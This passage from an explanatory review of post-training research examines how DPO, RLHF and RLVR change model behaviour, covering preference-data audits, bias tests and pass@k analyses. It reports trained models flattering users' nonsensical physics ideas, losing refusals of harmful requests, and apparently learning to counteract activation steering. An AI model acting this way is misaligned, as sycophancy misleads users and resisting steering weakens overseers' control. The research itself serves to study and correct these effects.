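- When users presented nonsensical but profound-sounding ideas about physics, it praised them, while the model before DPO had answered neutrally.
- It became better at naming the benchmark that a test question came from.
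- It learned to write a peculiar kind of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The rejected answers had politely declined.

Hardly anyone would think to test for the last of these. The benchmark finding matters more for reasoning scores because it is a reason to check whether the training data overlap with the test, although a model that can name a benchmark doesn't necessarily know its answers.

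The physics finding shows how a general test can miss a specific change. On a broad set of sycophancy tests, the Llama model already scored high after SFT, and DPO changed its score only slightly. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that sycophantic agreement more than doubled in OLMo-3-7B during DPO. The two studies used different models and tests, so both results may be right, but the same preference pairs may not increase sycophancy by the same amount in every model.

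These findings came from searching a data set whose contents were unknown. In the test described earlier, Bhalla and colleagues instead planted known traits by giving 5% of the prompts new or rewritten answers. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared in about half of the model's answers on a general benchmark suite. Goodfire says this test confirmed that it can both find and remove such a trait. But in the paper, the researchers built a detector for each trait in advance, using separate examples of it, so the test is a good one for the remedies but doesn't show whether the method can discover a trait that nobody is looking for.

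Tests by outside groups on other data sets would be stronger evidence than Goodfire's own tests. The company has published a tool for exploring the Dolci data, so others can at least read the preference pairs behind its findings.

### Four ways to keep a habit out of the model

Once developers know that the pairs reward an unwanted habit, they can change the data or the training. Bhalla and colleagues compared four remedies:

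- **Filtering** removes the pairs, or just the words, that show the habit.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the prompt during training that asks for the habit, such as "State all claims with definitive, authoritative confidence". The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.
- **Steering** adds the habit's direction to the model's activations during training, and stops doing so afterwards.
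- **Reward shaping** subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to how strongly an answer shows the habit.

Inoculation prompting encourages an unwanted behavior during training so that the model learns less of it. DPO rewards a change from the model's starting point, so if the instruction already makes a confident answer likely, the model has less to learn from a pair in which the confident answer won. Ideally, the model associates the confidence with the instruction and loses it when the instruction is removed. Steering works in much the same way, except that it changes the model's internal activations instead of the prompt.

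Reward shaping lets a developer push a habit below its starting rate even if the data favour it, which filtering alone can't do. If overconfident answers win 70% of the time, the reward gap is 0.85, and at β = 0.5 training multiplies the odds of overconfidence by 5.4. A penalty of 0.6 on overconfident answers reduces the gap to 0.25 and the factor to 1.6. A penalty of 1.2 makes the gap negative, so training roughly halves the odds.

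Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping all substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour for the planted traits. Filtering individual words worked less well for traits such as formality, which are spread over a whole answer.

The remedies were less precise for habits that occur together. In one experiment, the researchers tried to reduce bold text, dashes, emoji, horizontal lines or tables, one at a time, and could measure the result exactly by searching the answers. Filtering words and shaping the reward reduced formatting the most, with little loss of accuracy on the benchmark suite, but targeting one element usually reduced the others too. Detectors based on SAE features had fewer side effects but reduced the targeted element less. A penalty for long answers might similarly make a model check its work less often.

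Restoring refusals of harmful requests was even harder. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from this experiment. When they steered on the chosen answers to strengthen refusals, the trained model became less responsive to the refusal direction, perhaps because it had learned to counteract the steering. Steering on the rejected answers worked better. Only reward shaping fairly consistently made the model refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, and it kept much of the accuracy gained from DPO.

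No remedy fully removed the invented links or the flattery about physics. The best remedy for the links produced a statistically reliable reduction, but the average reductions in the flattery, the fan fiction and the naming of benchmarks could have been due to chance. The model still learned to write fan fiction after the researchers filtered out the fan fiction pairs. They found many more such stories in the SFT data and suspect that other, related pairs in the DPO data strengthened the habit. Increasing the penalty for sycophancy in general only brought it back to about its level after SFT, and very large penalties lowered accuracy on the benchmark suite. Removing the pairs that seem to teach a habit therefore may not prevent it.

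### Describing what raters prefer

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) also use SAEs to search for unexpected preferences, but they don't need access to the model that will be trained. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. An SAE then describes these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. An AI model names each feature from examples, and a second model uses that name to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels match its activity. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

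A preference data set may fail to teach a behavior because the raters have no preference about it, or because the answers they compare never differ in that respect. If no answer contains a check, for example, raters cannot express a preference for checking. A developer can find this second problem by examining the answers before paying anyone to judge them.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven data sets and found that the same property can help an answer win in one and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes, for example, helped on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers who mix data sets may therefore be training on contradictory preferences. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, and giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by 7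 points. A model could learn from this to sound certain when it isn't.

The numbers can also mislead. In the Community Alignment data, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although most raters were politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that these answers lost simply because sustainability had little to do with the questions. A reward model trained on this data might still learn to penalise the subject where it is relevant.

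The SAE features predicted the raters' choices less well than an ordinary reward model, but a person can read what the features stand for. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average and the reward model scored 0.766. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead uses a language model to propose the principles behind a set of choices. Movva and colleagues report that their SAE method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

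In Chatbot Arena, the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its accuracy in other areas, including mathematics, did not change significantly. They did not train a language model with this reward model, so the test doesn't show how much a chatbot's behaviour would change. Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions by training language models, though mostly on one data set.

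Movva and colleagues filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Correctness may determine most of the labels on such questions, and text embeddings probably don't capture it. The preference in HH-RLHF for direct answers over hedged ones may therefore not hold when people judge solutions to mathematics problems.

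## Comparing models before and after preference training

A developer can test a prediction about preference data by measuring a model's behaviour before and after training on the data. Comparing a chatbot with its base model is easy to misread, because the two usually differ in SFT data and prompt format as well as preference data, often in ways the developer has not published. Any of these differences could explain why one reasons better.

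### What to hold fixed

Suppose a developer wants to know whether certain preference pairs make a model check its work more often. The two versions of the model should start from the same SFT checkpoint and differ only in whether their training data includes those pairs. If the developer simply deletes the pairs, the second version also trains on less data, which can itself change its scores. *Olmo 3* reports that adding preference pairs improved scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, only up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores kept improving beyond that range. The developer should therefore replace the deleted pairs with others whose two answers contain the same amount of checking.

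The developer also needs a control for effects that don't depend on which answer won. The developer can either assign the labels at random or swap them all. The table shows both controls for the earlier example, in which the model starts with a checking rate of 10%, checked answers win 70% of the time and β is 0.5. The measured rates are invented.

| Labels | Checking rate predicted by the formula | Measured checking rate |
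|---|---|---|
| As collected | 38% | 35% |
| Random | 10% | 16% |
| Swapped | 2% | 5% |

Random labels favour neither answer, so the formula predicts no change. The rise to 16% must have another cause, perhaps a general drift towards longer answers. The raters' preferences then explain roughly 19 of the 25 points gained. Lee and colleagues found that reversed labels also raised their mathematics score, so they could not credit the whole gain to correct labels. The OLMo team ran a similar control for RLVR, with random rewards, and saw no gain.

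Training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples, can also give different results. If the checking rate has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, comparing one run of each version reliably detects only differences above about 8 points. With five runs of each, the threshold falls to about 4 points.

A model's score on the same test varies between runs because the model samples its answers. When the OLMo team evaluated 14 models three times each, the standard deviation averaged 0.25 points on MATH and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. If a developer averages three evaluations of each checkpoint, a difference of more than about 0.4 points on MATH or 2.4 on GPQA is unlikely to come from sampling alone. These thresholds don't account for differences between training seeds.

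Finally, both versions need the same prompt format and the same method of reading their answers. The test questions also must not appear in either version's training data. Several well-known experiments from psychology did not meet these conditions, partly because the models' developers had not released what the researchers needed.

### Intuitive errors that disappeared

Psychologists use cognitive reflection tests to find out whether people look beyond their first idea. For example, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When was the cave half full? Many people answer 30 days, but the right answer is 59. In a study published in 2023, researchers gave 150 newly written questions of this kind to people and to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The table shows some of the results.

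| Who answered | Intuitive wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | under 5% | 15% |
| GPT-3 curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The small models rarely gave the intuitive answer because they mostly didn't understand the question. Intuitive errors became more common as the models grew, then fell sharply with ChatGPT. RLHF is one of several possible reasons for the fall.

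Model size is unlikely to explain the first step, from davinci-003 to ChatGPT-3.5. OpenAI made the newer model by fine-tuning the older one for chat, so the two were probably about the same size.

Written-out reasoning explains part of the change. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out some reasoning in 97% of its answers, while davinci-003 replied with a brief phrase or sentence. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, although its correct answers only rose from 5% to 28%. But the ChatGPT models could evidently solve most of these problems without writing out their reasoning. When the researchers told them not to explain it, ChatGPT-3.5 was about as accurate as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy only fell from 95% to 88%.

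They may have learned to do so from similar puzzles in their training data. The researchers wrote new questions, so the models could not have memorised the exact wording, but all questions of one type had the same structure. After seeing seven solved examples, davinci-003 improved from 12% to 92% on questions like the one about the bats. Similar examples in training could have had the same effect on ChatGPT.

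This explanation works less well for a second test, whose questions each contained a false assumption. One example was how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, when it was Noah who took them. These questions varied much more, but correct answers still rose from 18% for davinci-003 to 74% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 88% for ChatGPT-4.

OpenAI had also changed its human feedback data by having its trainers write both sides of practice conversations. It did not publish the data or a version of the model trained without that data, so nobody outside the company could test whether the change caused the improvement.

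Newer systems can do very well on the same questions. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) turned them into multiple-choice problems for the system Jev, which answered 99% correctly. Jev also got 96% right on control versions in which the intuitive answer was correct, so it had not just learned to avoid intuitive answers. However, the questions are no longer new, and Jev or its makers may have seen them before.

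Some current models still make intuitive errors when they play a role. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave reflection tests to models simulating human personas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no intuitive errors, and GPT-5.6 Sol made one in 2,400 responses. Claude Sonnet 5 made them in 33.3% of its answers on one test and 25.5% on another, but most of these errors disappeared when the researchers turned off its thinking mode. The model may have used its reasoning to imitate people who get such questions wrong, so these rates are poor evidence of how it behaves by default.

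Intuition can also mislead models on less familiar problems. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models to judge the effects of policies. Writing out their reasoning generally multiplied the models' odds of a right answer by about 17, but only by about 5 when the true effect was counter-intuitive. The models were right only 39% of the time about a well-known experiment in which a daycare centre fined parents for late pick-ups.

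### Biases that grew after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that tuning could make models' judgements less rational. They tested three biases:

- **The decoy effect.** A buyer is choosing between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one. Adding a third phone that is clearly worse than one of them, but not the other, makes people more likely to choose the phone that beats it.
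- **The certainty effect.** People often prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. When both options are risky, they are more willing to choose the one with the higher average.
- **Belief bias.** People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" sounds right, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

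For the first two biases, the score is how much more often the model picks the option the bias favours when the researchers add the decoy or make one prize certain. For belief bias, the score is how much more often the model is right when common sense points to the correct answer than when the argument uses made-up words. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction. The arrows run from each base model to its tuned version.

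| Bias | GPT-3 davinci → davinci-003 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | T5 → Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favouring the expensive option | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.02 → −0.18 |
| Decoy favouring the cheap option | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.05 → −0.03 | −0.15 → 0.20 |
| Certainty | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.01 → 0.26 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

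The certainty effect and belief bias grew in all three families, though the change in T5's certainty score was not statistically significant. The results for decoys were mixed. Flan-T5 already chose the expensive option nearly every time without a decoy, so its decoy score could hardly rise.

The researchers let the tuned models write an answer, but for the base models they calculated which of several possible answers was most probable. The test format affected at least one result. When the researchers first showed the Mistral base model some unrelated choices, such as between a white and a black shirt, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. But the examples also raised Mistral-Instruct's score, and the other base models still showed little bias when given examples, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

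The evidence about RLHF itself is weaker. *Instructed to Bias* attributes the rise in the certainty score from 0.24 for davinci-002 to 0.67 for davinci-003 to reinforcement learning. This assumes that davinci-002 had only instruction tuning, a form of SFT. But the researchers who ran the reflection tests wrote that OpenAI had used RLHF since davinci-002. If they were right, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Mistral-Instruct and Flan-T5 had only instruction tuning, so their results are evidence about SFT rather than preference data.

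These findings are consistent with the reflection tests. The two studies mostly agree about davinci-003, which made many intuitive errors and had some of the highest bias scores. The intuitive errors did not disappear until ChatGPT. GPT-4 gave no intuitive answers on the reflection test, but it still had a certainty score of 0.20 and a score of 0.41 for invalid arguments.

One reason is that the bias questions about phones and prizes have no right answer, so a line of algebra can't correct a preference for a guaranteed prize the way it can correct the intuitive error in the bat-and-ball problem. The tuned models usually answered the bias questions by naming an option without working anything out.

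A low bias score also doesn't always mean good judgement. In the decoy test, GPT-3 davinci almost always chose the last option, whatever it was. It wasn't comparing the options, so the decoy couldn't affect it the way it affects people. On the belief questions, the GPT-3 models became both more accurate and more biased with tuning. This can happen because a model must understand a question to be misled by it.

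### Reluctance that looked like failed inference

A wrong answer on a reasoning test may reflect how readily a model answers rather than how well it reasons. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave GPT and Llama 2 models several tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and intend. According to IEEE Spectrum, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on every test except the faux pas test.

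In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without knowing an important fact. For example, Ann tells Ben that the soup is awful, unaware that he made it. The test question is whether Ann knew that he had. Readers infer that she didn't, although the story doesn't state this. GPT-4 could fail this question because it can't make the inference, or because it avoids committing to a conclusion that the story doesn't state.

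Strachan and colleagues separated these explanations by rephrasing the question to ask about likelihood. In the soup example, it would ask whether Ann more likely knew or didn't know. A model that can't make the inference should still do badly, but a cautious model can give its best guess without claiming to be certain. They concluded that GPT did poorly because it was "hyperconservative" about committing to conclusions, not because it failed to make the inference.

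A model could also pass the rephrased question by always answering that the speaker didn't know. To rule this out, the test needs similar stories in which the speaker clearly did know, as the reflection test needed questions whose intuitive answer is correct. Counting refusals to commit separately from wrong answers also helps, since a change in either can move the score.

We can't tell from the study whether RLHF made GPT-4 reluctant, because OpenAI did not release an earlier checkpoint for comparison. Raters' apparent bias against expressed doubt would make the model less reluctant, though OpenAI may also have trained it to avoid unsupported claims. The models are from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how current models handle such stories.

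### Swapping the tuning data

A stronger design varies the base model and the tuning data separately. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two SFT data sets, Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which covers more than a thousand language tasks. They trained each model on each data set with three seeds and measured 32 biases in each of the twelve resulting models. Models trained on the same data should have similar biases if the biases came from that data, while models with the same base should if the biases came from pretraining.

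The models' biases were more similar among models with the same base than among models with the same tuning data. The researchers grouped the models by their bias scores and rated the quality of the groups from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, while grouping by tuning data scored 0.028, little better than the 0.014 for random groups. A more detailed comparison, based on thousands of individual scenarios, gave 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for tuning data. Both of these scores were significantly better than chance, so the tuning data had some effect.

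With their original tuning data, OLMo scored −0.32 on the belief bias test for valid arguments and T5 scored 0.50. After the tuning data was swapped, most models based on OLMo still had negative scores, and most based on T5 still had positive ones.

Using several seeds was important because some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The average over three seeds was more reliable, but its correlation with the original models' scores was still only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

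Tuning still matters despite this result. On the belief test for invalid arguments, OLMo's score rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after tuning, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. If both data sets strengthen the same bias in every model, grouping the models by data set will not reveal it. The experiment explains why tuned models differ from each other, while *Instructed to Bias* compares them with their base models. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a model with hidden tendencies and that tuning affects how strongly they show.

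OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the cause may not be their pretraining data. To save computing power, the researchers trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. These shortcuts are less likely to explain the pattern, because the researchers also found it in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully fine-tuned. None of these experiments used preference data. The closest equivalent is Murthy and colleagues' experiment on polite speech, in which the starting model also seemed to matter more than the feedback data.

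### What open checkpoints make possible

The OLMo team released checkpoints from the end of each training stage, so outsiders can find changes that later cancel out. With closed models, they can usually test only the final version. The table gives scores for the two 7B models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and PopQA tests factual knowledge.

| Test | Instruct: SFT → DPO → RL | Think: SFT → DPO → RL |
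|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 18.0 → 28.4 → 32.9 | 57.9 → 60.6 → 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 |
| PopQA | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 |

The Instruct model's PopQA score rose during DPO and then fell during reinforcement learning, ending 2.4 points below its score after SFT. Comparing only the SFT and final scores could make the preference data look responsible for the drop. On LiveCodeBench, the Instruct model's entire gain came after DPO. DPO lowered the Think model's MATH score by 2 points but raised its AIME 2025 score by 5.1, so the same stage can have opposite effects on the scores of two mathematics tests.

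The stages run in sequence, which makes each one's contribution harder to measure. In a separate experiment, *Olmo 3* compared 7B Think models trained with and without DPO and RLVR. The average score over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added and 74.1 with both. DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points with it. On AIME 2025, DPO added 5.1 points without RLVR but only 1.8 with it, which suggests that RLVR can produce some of the same gain. The team evaluated each model only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

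To isolate the effect of the preference data, the team also trained the same 7B SFT checkpoint on different sets of preference pairs. BigBenchHard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Preference data | MATH | BigBenchHard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| Pairs labelled by a GPT judge | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
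| Pairs labelled by model size | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
| Both | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 |

The size-labelled pairs raised the MATH score more but lowered the IFEval score. The BigBenchHard result is harder to explain, because the two sets of pairs raised the score by 5.9 and 1.8 points separately but by 19.2 points together. The model may learn habits from each set that work well together, or the mixture may only have changed the format of its answers. Repeating the runs with new seeds and reading the answers would help decide between these explanations.

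*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study from outside the OLMo team, tested how models judge sources, using the OLMo 3 checkpoints after SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR. The models barely distinguished fabricated statistics from sound ones, scoring 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 at the four stages, where 0 means no distinction. The weakness was already present after SFT, so preference training did not create it. The models were much better at detecting incoherent descriptions of methods. Their score on that test fell from 0.44 to 0.39 after DPO before rising to 0.61, although the paper describes the improvement as steady.

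Because the data are also open, researchers can rerun a single stage with their own changes. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reran the DPO stage of the 7B Instruct model on eight GPUs, using the released SFT checkpoint and Dolci pairs. A university group could run the same stage with random or swapped preference labels.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares closely matched treated and control versions of OLMo 2, both post-trained with the Allen Institute's own scripts. The researchers scored both models by the probabilities they assigned to fixed texts, with no sampling, and a repeat gave identical scores. They disclosed that one training stage of the treated model had run on GPUs with more memory. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this comparison on GPT-4, because the company has not released the model's SFT checkpoint or preference pairs.

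## Testing for new ability by sampling many answers

The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA* and tested it with SFT. They trained a 65B base model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, mostly from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, without any preference data.

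Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with those of other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of the prompts, and at least as good as that of davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, on 65%. A thousand examples were evidently enough to make a competent chatbot. But the experiment is weak evidence about reasoning, because the researchers wrote most of the test prompts around their own interests and those of their friends, and the raters gave an overall preference, which depends heavily on style.

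*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a reply to *LIMA*, trained models by SFT on mathematics and other multi-step tasks. Improvements in style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that a small OLMo 2 model learned the form of a solution from a little SFT and improved its reasoning during reinforcement learning. Neither result settles whether the better reasoning was a new ability, because a model that reasons well nearly every time after training may already have done so once in twenty attempts before it.

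Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the hypothesis measurable by asking how short a program can be and still reach a given score when it has access to a model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or small changes to the weights. Without help, the base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 545 characters of plain text, brought the 32B OLMo 3 base model to 72.2%.

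The same study also gives the critics some support. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought that model to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely raised the score. For SmolLM3, a 3B model, the best achievable score was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after it, although the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems. Whether post-training looks superficial therefore depends on the score required, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold.

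### Counting successes over many attempts

A more direct test gives the starting model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail it when allowed only one answer. With 64 attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 96% chance of at least one correct answer. If training raises the success rate to 80%, the single-answer score on that problem rises by 75 points, but training has only made the model more likely to produce a solution it could already find within 64 attempts.

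| Success rate per attempt | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 10% |

The last row shows that a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will usually appear unable to solve it, even with 1,024 samples. When all k attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/k at 95% confidence, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024.

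Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing k answers once gives only a yes or a no for each problem, which is a noisy estimate. The standard method, which Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021 for programming tests, samples a larger number n of answers, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n answers, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers that are all wrong. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 3, that share is 56/120, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

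Putting the observed rate, 2/10, into the first formula instead gives 49%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. The estimator is unbiased because any k of the n independent answers are a fair sample of k attempts. A test's overall pass@k is the average over its problems.

### How the starting model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR on three kinds of task. Other groups had released most of the trained models.

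| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 base models with 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

For mathematics, the researchers compared base models with versions trained by applying RLVR directly to them. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings. The researchers typically drew 128 answers per problem on the larger tests and 1,024 on AIME and AMC.

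The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem. The base models' scores rose faster as the number of attempts grew, and they overtook the trained models somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results were nearly 30% ahead of their base models on that test with one attempt, but the base models still overtook them with more attempts.

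The lists of solved problems show the same thing. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* points out that curves can cross like this when training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.1%. The average score with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. The trained model would still usually solve the second problem within a few thousand attempts, so a crossing is evidence of lost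 ability only within the number of attempts tested.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tracked the model during training. The table shows percentages for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, new problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
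|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Longer training improved the model's results with one attempt but reduced the number of new Omni-MATH problems it could solve in 256 attempts. However, the base model overtook the trained models less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, though only by 0.2 to 1.2 points, or one to six of the 500 problems, which could be due to chance. Three of the six also matched or slightly beat the base model on the new Omni-MATH problems.

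Part of the decline comes from a loss of variety in the trained model's answers. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered pass@128, although a stronger penalty preserved pass@64 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

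DeepSeek used SFT to train a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from its stronger R1 model, and this version scored well above the base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR relies on reasoning the base model can already produce.

### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

The comparison assumes that a model has solved a problem if it gives the correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random from this range has a 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ = 23% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 256 guesses, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model with more varied answers may gain more from lucky guesses than a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong number.

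To check whether the models had guessed correct answers, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found correct reasoning for 5 of the base model's 6 clear cases and 4 of the trained model's 6. Luck also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the AIME sample is tiny.

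Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied misleading arguments, proposed a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if both the result and the reasoning are correct. The estimator is the same, except that c counts only these answers.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found correct solutions too. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

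An 8B reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers counted the verdicts in three ways, from lenient (one favourable verdict is enough) to strict (every verdict must be favourable). They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. However, the measure requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that finds a valid solution but skips steps gets no credit. Part of the lead over the base model may therefore reflect a habit of writing out every step.

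Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding the final answer can favour good reasoning. Let g be the share of answers with correct reasoning, a the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right result, and b the same chance for faulty reasoning. The average reward is ga + (1 − g)b. Answers with correct reasoning score (1 − g)(a − b) above this on average, and those with faulty reasoning score g(a − b) below it. With g = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the average reward is 0.26, and the differences are +0.64 and −0.16. GRPO therefore makes correct reasoning more common if a is greater than b.

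This argument is about how often the model reasons correctly. If g is zero, training has no correct reasoning to reinforce, and the proof doesn't show that it can create any. The reward also doesn't remove faulty reasoning quickly. When the team repeated the training, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

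### Longer training

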